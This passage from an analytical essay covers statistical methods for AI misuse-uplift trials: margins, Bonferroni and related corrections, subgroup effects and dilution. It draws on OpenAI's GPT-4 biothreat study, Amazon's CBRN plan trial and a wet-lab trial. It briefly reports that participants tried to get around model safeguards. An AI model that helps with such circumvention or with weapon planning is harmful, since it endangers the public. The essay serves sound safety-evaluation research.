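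Multiplying the results together does not solve the problem, because the uncertainty multiplies too. Five trials that each exclude a 1.5-fold increase together exclude only a roughly 7.6-fold increase. Evaluators can solve this problem by keeping a comparison with a fixed baseline, even if they run it less often.

In a smaller, real example from Anthropic's card for Opus 4, uplift over the internet was 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift was only 11% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Opus 4's was 49% higher than Sonnet 4's. On a separate set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic treated a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence against a worrying capability. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, but the test's designers expected human experts to score only about 0.10. Anthropic acknowledged that such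 comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

### Whether anyone can defend a margin for very rare harms

Some researchers doubt that anyone can calculate a meaningful margin for an event that has never happened. Righetti sets out several of their reasons. Past data can hardly show whether to expect an attack once in 100 years or once in 10,000, so forecasters learn little from their mistakes. Experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. Estimates of severity depend heavily on a small chance of extreme disaster. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average death toll of 1 to 4.5 million for an epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4 to 1.1 million. Anthropic says its staff disagree about whether they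 can meaningfully estimate the size of the risk.

The margin depends heavily on how many graduates would attempt an attack. If a government will tolerate an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual epidemic risk, Righetti's central estimate of that number gives a margin of about 3 points. The margin ranges from 0.3 points at the top of the estimate's 90% range to 32 points at the bottom. For a base rate of 1%, a trial would need roughly 120 people in each group to exclude an effect of 3 points and about 12,000 in each to exclude one of 0.3 points.

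One reason to set a margin anyway is that developers have to make release decisions whether or not they can estimate the risk well. A developer who releases a model after a trial with an upper bound of 7 points has accepted the possibility of a 7-point uplift, even without naming a margin. Righetti argues that an explicit calculation at least lets people see which assumptions they disagree about, and recommends combining it with qualitative evidence. A purely verbal standard doesn't avoid the difficulty. Anthropic says in its risk report that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk of an attack should be a high priority, but developers can't test a trial result against that phrase.

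The objections show that evidence alone cannot determine the margin, but evaluators can still choose one as a policy decision and state their assumptions. They could publish a strict margin and a lenient one and test against both. A trial that rules out an effect as large as the strict margin should reassure even readers who expect many attackers, while one that cannot rule out an effect as large as the lenient margin should worry even those who expect very few. On Righetti's figures, these margins could be 0.3 and 32 points. The wet-lab trial's upper bound of 6.9 points lies between them, so whether it is reassuring depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which no trial of an AI model can measure.

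## Corrections for many comparisons and strict decision rules

Evaluators usually measure more than one outcome. They may score several tasks in several ways, with separate results for students and experts, and test each score for uplift. If one significant result is enough to report uplift, each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. Researchers therefore often require stronger evidence from each test, which makes real uplift easier to miss.

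If a model gives no help and m tests are independent, then:

chance of at least one significant result = 1 − (1 − α)^m

If no real effects exist and each independent test has a significance level (α) of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives 22% for ten tests because the agency allows each one only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. Scores from the same people usually rise and fall together, which reduces the risk of a false positive but doesn't remove it.

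### How the corrections work

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 50 tests at or below 5%, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. This limit holds however the test results are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which here is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. If the results are strongly correlated, the true chance is well below 5% and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

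The **Holm procedure** gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real effects. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat it and all the larger ones as non-significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient procedure that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, rather than the chance of any false finding. Researchers again sort the p-values, then find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × 0.05. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. The original proof assumes independent tests.

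Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. One group of outcomes produced 15 p-values, nine of them below 0.05. The four smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so three results are significant. Holm's method gives the same three, because the fourth would have to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure the fourth is significant too, since 0.0095 is below (4/15) × 0.05, or 0.0133. The fourth result was that fewer patients died on one treatment than on the other, so the choice of correction determines whether that difference counts as significant.

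Some studies with several outcomes need no correction. Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that researchers should correct only when any one significant result would be enough to support their overall claim. The FDA also sees no need for a correction when judging whether a trial met its goal if the researchers named a single main outcome in advance. The 2025 wet-lab trial did this, so its main test needed no correction.

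### The cost in power

The next table shows how much harder a Bonferroni correction makes it to detect an effect when a model truly raises scores by half a standard deviation. The calculations use one-sided tests and the normal approximation.

| Number of tests | Cut-off for each p-value | Power with 25 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 29% | 81 |
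| 10 | 0.005 | 21% | 94 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 9% | 124 |

With 25 people per group, a single test has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting this effect. Correcting for 50 tests limits false alarms but lowers each test's chance of detecting the effect to below 10%. By the formula for the minimum detectable effect, a gain would then have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

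### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats, and its main result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet and GPT-4 and the other half to use only the internet, so each of the four groups had 25 people. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students assigned to it used the standard version, which sometimes refused.

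Every participant completed five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a threat. Experts who did not know which group an answer came from scored its accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10. OpenAI also measured the time taken and how difficult participants found each task.

Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students, although OpenAI suggests that this may partly reflect the models' tendency to write long answers. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to time or perceived difficulty.

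OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of measure, task and cohort, for a total of 50 tests (5 × 5 × 2). None was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and a second method based on ranks gave the same result. OpenAI does not say how many tests it corrected for. The cut-off would be 0.001 if it corrected for all 50, and 0.005 if it corrected for only the ten accuracy tests.

A real effect could easily have produced this result. Suppose GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation on all five tasks. If the five accuracy tests were independent, there would be about a 61% chance that none of them reached significance at a cut-off of 0.001. The chance would probably be higher because the same people did all five tasks.

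In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction. It gives no p-value there and doesn't specify whether the difference concerns the experts, the students or both. Walsh later wrote that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, which is a broader claim because the footnote covers only total accuracy.

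The total can be significant even when no single task is, because adding up five tasks averages out some of the luck in each one. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between a person's scores on any two tasks, a gain of half a standard deviation on every task becomes a gain of about 0.75 standard deviations in the total. One uncorrected test of the total would then have about 85% power, compared with 9% for each task after correcting for 50 tests.

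OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. This claim puts an upper bound on the uplift, which a non-significant result can't support. The result in the footnote supports it better. If the experts' 0.88-point gain was significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, then the 90% confidence interval lay entirely above zero. The interval for a t-test is symmetrical around the estimate, so its upper end was below twice 0.88, or 1.76 points. OpenAI had not set a margin for judging whether a gain of up to 1.76 points is mild, and it called for research into what size of effect would be meaningful.

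OpenAI also recognised that its statistical method, like many standard ones, mainly guarded against false positives, while false negatives may do much more harm when the capabilities are dangerous. It acknowledged that with 100 participants it could have detected only very large effects. These are good reasons to report the uncorrected result more prominently than in a footnote.

According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI reported later in 2024 that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack, and it raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium". Because o1-preview is a stronger model than GPT-4, that finding doesn't settle how much GPT-4 helped.

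### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used a needless Bonferroni correction to make a significant result disappear, the opposite of p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many tests until one reaches significance. The correction is meant for "fishing expeditions" with no clear hypothesis, but this study's main question was obviously whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

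This is a strong objection, because one test of total accuracy would have answered that question with far more power than 50 separate tests, and by Rubin's and the FDA's reasoning it would have needed no correction. But OpenAI's report lists five measures and two cohorts without naming a main outcome. Picking experts' accuracy after seeing the results means picking the largest of the four reported gains in accuracy and completeness. Even correcting only for testing total accuracy once in each cohort would lower the cut-off to 0.025, and without the p-value readers can't tell whether the result would pass. Repeating the study with more experts and a single preregistered test, as Marcus proposed, would settle the matter.

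Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among experts the group with GPT-4 led on all five. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens once in 32 tries, and called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

As with the steps in the wet-lab trial, these results are not independent, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, a model that gave no help would lead on all five about one time in ten, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one time in six. Marcus quotes a colleague who expected a combined analysis to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons favoured GPT-4, but those comparisons are not independent either.

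Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and described this as a fourfold increase. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time (a one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test). The approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus chose this example from several tasks, so the 17% figure understates how easily chance could produce such a result. The counts are too small to establish or rule out a fourfold increase, so Marcus was right that the result deserved a follow-up.

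Marcus says that OpenAI did not report which test it used, but OpenAI's appendix names the one-sided t-test. He also says that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. A non-inferiority test can still show that uplift is below a chosen margin, but OpenAI did not run one.

### Amazon's joint rule

OpenAI corrected for many tests, which made uplift hard to report. Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, added other conditions for reporting uplift. The 527 participants, who had little or no relevant scientific training, wrote attack plans in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). In each domain, one group used only the internet and another had an AI model from the start. A third wrote a plan using only the internet, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans on many measures without knowing which had involved the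 model.

The researchers compared plans written with the model from the start against all the plans written without it, and revised plans against the same people's original versions. They counted a measure as showing material uplift only if the gain in both comparisons was significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale. Like OpenAI's researchers, they do not say how many tests they corrected for.

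Only the radiological domain met this rule. Yet the share of expert-level ratings for the model's instructions exceeded the researchers' 10% threshold in all four domains, with 69% for chemical, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological plans. Both results can be correct because the ratings have no comparison group. A model can give expert-level instructions without improving a plan much if people can find equally useful information online.

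But the joint rule makes real uplift easy to miss. The table gives the chance that a single measure passes, assuming a standard deviation in scores of 20% of the scale, 45 people per group, a correction for 25 tests, and a correlation of 0.5 between people's original and revised scores. The group size is close to Amazon's, and the other assumptions are illustrative.

| Requirement | True gain of 10% of the scale | True gain of 15% of the scale |
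|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level in new plans | 78% | 98% |
| Significant after correction in new plans, with a gain of at least 10% | 36% | 85% |
| The same in both new and revised plans | 21% | 81% |

A larger trial would barely help with the first of these effects. If the true gain is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed gain will fall below 10% about half the time by chance, however many people take part. Requiring an observed gain of 10% in both comparisons reduces the chance of meeting the threshold to between 25% and 30%. Any one measure can trigger a finding of uplift, so the chance of finding uplift in a whole domain is higher if the model helps on many measures.

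Gupta and colleagues defend the joint rule as a way to be confident that an apparent uplift is a substantive improvement and not statistical noise. The 10% condition also keeps a trivial difference in a very large trial from causing alarm. The team fixed its criteria before collecting data so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results. The comparison with new plans is also useful because nobody revised a plan without the model, so a second day's work could explain some of the improvement in the revised plans.

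These reasons make a finding of uplift more credible, but they don't make a negative result more reassuring. The researchers describe writing and revising plans as fundamentally different uses of a model, and in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. An attacker can choose whichever use works better. If a model helps people write plans but not revise them, the rule leads to a conclusion of no material uplift even though the danger is real. A better rule for detecting danger would flag a large gain in either comparison and then check it in a new trial, with a control group that also revises its plans.

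Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and a retest with the same framework found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but a rule that often misses gains near its threshold can't show that such gains have disappeared.

### Requiring absence on every outcome

Requiring every test to pass has the opposite effect when the tests start from the presumption that a model is dangerous. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) describes a buyer who accepts a product only if it meets several standards. Upholstery fabric, for example, has to meet nine, including standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level, with the null hypothesis that the fabric fails it, and accepts the fabric only if every null hypothesis is rejected.

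Berger proved that the chance of accepting unsuitable fabric is then at most 5%, without any correction. Unsuitable fabric fails at least one standard, so the buyer can accept it only if the test for that standard wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the fabric to pass other tests as well cannot raise that chance. Statisticians call this the **intersection-union principle**, because the null hypothesis is a union ("the fabric fails at least one standard") and the buyer accepts the fabric only at the intersection, when it passes every test. Schuirmann's two one-sided tests for equivalence work in the same way.

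An evaluator can apply this to AI models by setting a margin for each outcome, running a non-inferiority test on each at the 5% level, and reporting that meaningful uplift is absent only if every test rules out uplift as large as its margin. If the true uplift on at least one outcome reaches its margin, the chance of wrongly reporting that meaningful uplift is absent is at most 5%. This holds for any number of outcomes, whether or not they are correlated. A Bonferroni correction is therefore unnecessary and would make it harder to clear harmless models.

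The drawback is a higher rate of false alarms, because a harmless model has to pass every test. The table assumes a base rate of 10%, a 10-point margin, independent outcomes and a model that gives no help.

| Outcomes that must all pass | Chance of clearing the model with 112 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 112 |
| 5 | 33% | 203 |
| 10 | 11% | 241 |

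Positively correlated outcomes reduce the loss of power, since a model that passes one test is then more likely to pass the others. Drug trials that have to show a benefit on more than one outcome also lose power. According to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 64 people per group for a single outcome, 78 if success on either of two is enough, and 83 if both have to succeed. The FDA refuses to let researchers recover the lost power by testing each outcome at a looser significance level, such as 6% or 7%, because that would weaken the evidence for each one.

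Amazon's rule also requires tests to agree, but their null hypothesis is that there is no uplift. Requiring both comparisons to agree therefore limits false alarms rather than missed uplift. An all-must-pass rule guards against wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, so an evaluator worried about missed uplift should require agreement before declaring a model safe rather than before declaring it dangerous.

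The guarantee no longer holds if evaluators report only the outcomes that passed. Suppose a model's true uplift is exactly at the margin on ten independent outcomes. The chance that at least one test wrongly excludes meaningful uplift is then about 40%. Publishing that result alone is the kind of selective reporting that the Bonferroni correction was meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore have to list in advance every outcome that a claim of absence covers. The wet-lab trial's counts exclude a 10-point rise on the full sequence but not in cell culture, so they can't support a claim of absence that covers both.

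OpenAI's design could have supported a claim of no meaningful uplift on any of its ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks in two cohorts) only with a very wide margin. The margin would have to be about one standard deviation to give an 80% chance of excluding meaningful uplift on all ten, assuming 25 people per group, independent results and no true uplift. An uplift that moved an average participant above about 80% of the people working without the model would still be within that margin.

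## Average effects that hide gains for a few people or tasks

Even if the average gain is within the equivalence margin, some participants may gain much more. An attack needs only one successful person or small group, and whoever succeeds is likely to be unusually able, persistent or good at getting help from a model. Most trials compare group averages, so a large gain for a few people can go undetected when most participants gain nothing.

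Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 5% to 60% for one user in 20 and makes no difference to anyone else. The average gain is 0.05 × 55, or 2.75 percentage points. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the 2025 wet-lab trial, the evaluators would expect roughly four successes without the model and six with it. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time (using the normal approximation), and 80% power would require about 970 people in each group. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would not reveal the large gain for a few users either, because the average gain is below 5 points.

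If attackers resemble the participants, the average is still the right figure. A thousand such attackers would have 27 or 28 extra successes, the same as if everyone had gained 2.75 points. But attackers are not a random sample. If the users who respond to the model made up 20% of attackers instead of 5%, the attackers' average gain would be 11 points, four times the trial's estimate. McCaslin and colleagues warn that uplift could depend on many user characteristics that nobody fully understands yet. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of terrorists' characteristics their participants should share.

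When the outcome is a score, the average can be misleading even if the participants are representative. Suppose a plan is dangerous only if it scores at least 8 out of 10. A model that raises one plan in ten from 2 to 9 creates dangerous plans but raises the average by only 0.7, which is less than a model that raises every plan from 2 to 3 and creates no dangerous ones.

### Gains and losses that cancel

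If a model raises the success rate by 20 points for half its users and lowers it by 20 points for the other half, the average effect is zero, and comparing averages will not reveal the gains, however large the sample. In a simulated example from *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026), success stories raised engagement by 0.505 among human users and lowered it by 0.418 among AI bots, so the population average rose by only 0.043.

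In a misuse trial, one person's loss does not make another person's gain less dangerous. Outside the trial, someone the model hinders can also stop using it, whereas a participant told to use it may continue.

An average may also have hidden a gain on one part of a task in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On a six-part virology exercise, novices with models averaged 0.534 and those with only the internet averaged 0.582, but the difference was not significant. The model group scored significantly higher on the fourth part, while the internet group did better on the second, third and fifth. Someone who knew this could use a model for the fourth part alone. But only about 15 people did the exercise, and with six independent comparisons there is a 26% chance of at least one significant difference even if models make no difference to any part.

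### Ways to look beyond the average

An **interaction test** checks whether the effect differs between kinds of people, such as those with and without programming experience. It needs a large sample because it compares two effects, each estimated from only some of the participants. In a trial of N people split evenly between two groups, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N. If half the participants have the trait, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 4σ/√N, which is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect, a figure that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

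Gains limited to people with a rare trait are even harder to detect. In the invented example, each group of 77 would include only about four people who respond to the model. Even if the evaluators knew who they were, Fisher's exact test comparing the two sets of four would be significant only if all four with the model succeeded and all four without it failed, which would happen about 11% of the time.

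Other methods don't require anyone to identify the responsive users. Suppose the outcome is a normally distributed score, and 5% of users gain three standard deviations while the rest gain nothing. The average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, and a trial with 77 people in each group would detect that about 21% of the time. Evaluators could instead compare:

- **Quantiles.** The 95th percentile rises by about 0.6 standard deviations, four times as much as the average. But few people score that high, so a 95th percentile is much less precise than an average. For normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 2.1 times as large.
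- **Variances.** If a model added the same amount to every score, the spread would not change, so a different spread is evidence of uneven effects. Here the standard deviation rises by about 20%, and a standard F-test would detect this about 45% of the time. That test can give false alarms when scores are not normally distributed, and equal spreads do not prove that everyone gained equally.
- **Counts above a high threshold.** The share of people scoring at least two standard deviations above the internet group's average rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. Fisher's test would detect this only about 20% of the time, because so few people pass the threshold. The advantage of a count is that it measures what matters, if the threshold marks dangerous performance.

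Comparing variances adds nothing when the outcome is success or failure, because the success rate fixes the variance. A group in which 5% of people have a 60% chance of success and the rest have a 5% chance produces the same pattern of results as one in which everyone has a 7.75% chance.

Thresholds work best when almost nobody can pass them without a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend procedures that few or none of the comparison group can complete. If the success rate without the model were known to be zero, and the responsive 5% had a 55% chance of success with the model, a group of 77 would include at least one success about 88% of the time. One success would then show that the model can make a difference. But it is hard to know that the rate is zero. The Los Alamos researchers had trouble finding such a procedure, and most of their internet group eventually finished the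 one they used.

In a **crossover design**, each participant works both with and without the model. This removes differences between people from the comparison, and with enough repetitions it can show which individuals benefit. If results were independent and a person did ten comparable tasks in each condition, a rise in their chance of success from 5% to 60% would produce a significant difference about 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of design for written questions, with ten people alternating between conditions over two months. Crossover designs suit short questions better than laboratory work, because people who learn a technique with a model's help still know it when they lose access.

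### Why a two-group trial cannot identify who benefited

A two-group trial tests each person either with the model or without it, so it can't show how that person would have done in the other group. In the wet-lab trial, 55% of the internet group and 69% of the model group succeeded at cell culture. Even if these were the exact rates for all novices, the models might have helped 14% of people and hindered nobody, or helped 45% and hindered 31%. All four people who completed the core sequence with models might have failed without them, or all four might have succeeded anyway.

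Quantiles have the same limitation. A higher 95th percentile in the model group shows that the top scores are higher, but the people who achieved them might have been average without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the range and variance of individual effects. Researchers cannot estimate these from a trial that measures each person once without further assumptions.

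### Subgroups in the wet-lab trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of models depended on participants' characteristics, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The table shows the factor by which the odds ratio for the models' effect changes with each one-standard-deviation increase in a characteristic. A value above 1 means that people with more of that characteristic benefited more.

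| Characteristic | Change in the models' effect (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with language models | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches during the trial | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

The researchers had specified the first three tests before they learned who was in which group, but not the test for YouTube searches. They concluded that the effect did not differ substantially in any subgroup. The data support this better for experience with language models than for reasoning. The upper bound for experience is 1.16, which is fair evidence that experienced users did not benefit much more than others. The upper bound for reasoning is 2.27, so the models' effect on the odds of success could more than double with each standard deviation increase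 in reasoning ability.

Cell culture is also a poor test of whether a model helps the most capable participants. More than half the internet group succeeded at it, so many of these participants would have succeeded without a model. Their gains would be more likely to appear in the harder tasks that the subgroup tests left out.

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use did not predict success at cell culture and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and benefit. But the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship is still possible. The researchers did not randomise how much people used the models, and people who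 were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

### Experts, novices and tasks in other studies

In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' average gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students', which suggests that people with more expertise gain more. But OpenAI does not report a test of this difference. If both gains had the same standard error, the difference would be significant at the one-sided 5% level only if the experts' gain was at least about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

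The students also had the more restricted version of GPT-4. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and the students spent noticeable time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore have come from their training, the less restricted model or chance.

Research on ordinary work mostly suggests that AI helps experienced people least. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes did worse work. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI. If misuse follows this pattern, models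 will mainly help less skilled attackers catch up, and the average may overstate how much the most capable attackers gain. But a capable attacker may be working in an unfamiliar field, and so may need more advice than an expert programmer does in familiar code.

The benefit also varies greatly between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% overall. On one coding task the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, while on another both groups scored zero. The overall figure would therefore greatly understate the benefit to an attacker whose main obstacle was the first kind of task. The study is less informative about differences between people, because only ten participants answered the written questions for six of the eight sets of tasks.

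A significant result in one domain but not in others does not prove that the domains differ. Amazon's 2026 trial found material uplift only for radiological plans, but the true gains in the other three domains could have been nearly as large and narrowly missed the threshold. Showing that those gains were smaller would require a direct test of the difference between domains.

### The best individual results

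If the most capable few matter most, it makes sense to look at the top performers. The wet-lab trial's main outcome already measured top performance, because so few participants completed the core sequence. The models gave no visible advantage on that outcome, but nine successes are too few to rule one out.

Only an accuracy score of 10 represents full success, but scores close to it may also be worrying, so OpenAI counted high scores. With a threshold of either 7 or 8, OpenAI calls GPT-4's effect on the experts' total count "moderately large", but it was not statistically significant. Scores of 9 and 10 were too rare on four of the five tasks for a useful comparison.

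One person's outstanding score is weak evidence of uplift. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 77 people will on average score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean even if the model does nothing. The best overall score is also more likely to come from the larger group. In RAND's 2024 study, the highest-scoring plan came from one of the extra teams, which had a model, but so did 11 of the 15 teams overall. If models made no difference and the teams were otherwise alike, the best plan would still have come from a team with a model 73% of the time.

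### Finding subgroups by chance

A long enough search for the few who benefit, however, will find apparent uplift even when there is none. Testing four characteristics on each of five tasks takes 20 interaction tests. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

Significant results in small subgroups also exaggerate the effect. Suppose ten people in a subgroup have the model and ten don't, and one of those without it succeeds. Fisher's test is then significant only if at least six people with the model succeed, an apparent uplift of at least 50 percentage points. A significant result in a subgroup this small will therefore look alarming even if the true effect is small.

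Researchers usually guard against misleading subgroup results by specifying the subgroups in advance. This keeps the number of tests small and known, so that they can correct for it, and stops them choosing a subgroup because its result looks striking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to name the subgroups and outcomes before the trial, use interaction tests instead of testing each subgroup separately, and say so if the sample is too small. It also recommends measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI before randomisation and balancing the groups on both.

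An evaluator who prespecifies experts as a subgroup still needs enough of them to rule out a gain as large as the margin before claiming that experts gain nothing meaningful. Prespecification also does not help if the people who benefit share a trait that nobody thought to measure.

Researchers can still explore other subgroups if they label the results exploratory and test any worrying finding in a new trial. That trial can be small if the effect is as large as in the invented example. With ten responsive people in each group, Fisher's test would detect a rise from 5% to 60% about 79% of the time. A trial of unselected people would need nearly a thousand in each group to detect the average gain as reliably.

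## Study flaws that push results towards no difference

Even a large trial of the right people can miss uplift if the researchers run it carelessly. In drug trials, the two groups usually end up looking more alike when patients skip their pills, when the comparison group gets hold of the drug, or when assessors record outcomes wrongly. These flaws make it harder to show that a drug is better in a superiority trial, but easier to show that it is not meaningfully worse in a non-inferiority trial. A developer who hopes to report that a model gives no meaningful help therefore has little incentive to prevent similar flaws.

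Some flaws only add random scatter to the results, which widens the confidence interval and makes it harder to show or rule out uplift. Flaws that shrink the expected difference are more dangerous because a larger sample does not correct them.

### Participants who ignore the model and comparison groups that use one

Randomisation determines who may use a model, not who actually does. If users and non-users are otherwise alike, and the model helps only people who use it, then:

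expected difference = (share of the model group using AI − share of the comparison group using AI) × uplift for users

Suppose people succeed 10% of the time without a model and 25% of the time with one. The uplift is 15 points, above a 10-point margin. If 30% of the model group ignore the model and 10% of the comparison group secretly use one, the expected success rates are 20.5% and 11.5%. The expected difference falls to 9 points, inside the margin. The table uses the normal approximation and one-sided tests at the 5% level.

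| Share using AI (model group, comparison group) | Expected difference | Chance of detecting uplift, 100 per group | Chance of wrongly excluding 10 points, 100 per group | The same, 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 15 points | 89% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
| 70%, 10% | 9 points | 54% | 7% | 15% |
| 50%, 20% | 4.5 points | 22% | 29% | 96% |

In the bottom row, the larger trial almost always clears a model that gives its users 15 points of uplift. Adding participants makes this error more likely because it makes the estimate of the diluted difference more precise.

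AI use by the comparison group was a small problem in the 2025 wet-lab trial. Hong and colleagues report that 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, in at most a quarter of sessions, and that excluding them changed no conclusion. The effect of low use in the model group is harder to judge. Members of that group averaged 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

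Keeping a comparison group free of AI is also getting harder now that search engines show AI-written answers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot without such a group. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one, so a finding of no difference would not show that either was harmless.

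### Everyone assigned, or only those who complied

An **intention-to-treat analysis** compares people by the group they were assigned to, even if they didn't follow the assignment. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but the people who didn't follow it dilute the measured effect. A **per-protocol analysis** includes only people who followed the rules, which removes some of this dilution but may leave groups that differ in ability or motivation. Researchers testing for non-inferiority have often wanted both analyses to agree, since neither is reliable alone.

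In the wet-lab trial's cell culture task, the model group led by 13.6 percentage points among everyone assigned, and by 17.2 points in the per-protocol analysis of the 128 participants who complied. The 95% upper bound on the lead, calculated with Newcombe's method, rises from about 28 to about 32 points, so the per-protocol analysis makes a claim of no effect slightly harder to support.

However, compliance in that trial mostly meant attendance. Participants had to use their assigned resources at least once and either attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish every task early. Someone who attended every session but almost never consulted a model would still count, so this analysis did little to correct for dilution from low use.

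Another method divides the intention-to-treat difference by the difference in usage rates between the groups. In the invented example, dividing 9 points by 0.6 recovers the true effect of 15 points. The method keeps the randomised comparison, but it widens the confidence interval by the same factor and requires a yes-or-no definition of "use".

Low use could also change what the wet-lab trial rules out. For the full sequence of tasks, the 95% upper bound on uplift was 6.9 points. By the same calculation, the upper bound for actual users exceeds 10 points if more than about a quarter of the model group made no real use of the models and the four people in the internet group count as full users. The trial would then no longer exclude a 10-point uplift for actual users.

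### Refusals, deadlines and inexperience

When a model refuses a question, the participant is no better off than someone without the model. If it refuses a fifth of the questions that matter, uplift may fall by about a fifth, or by much more if a refusal at one step blocks all the later ones. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using models without safety classifiers. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues kept safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

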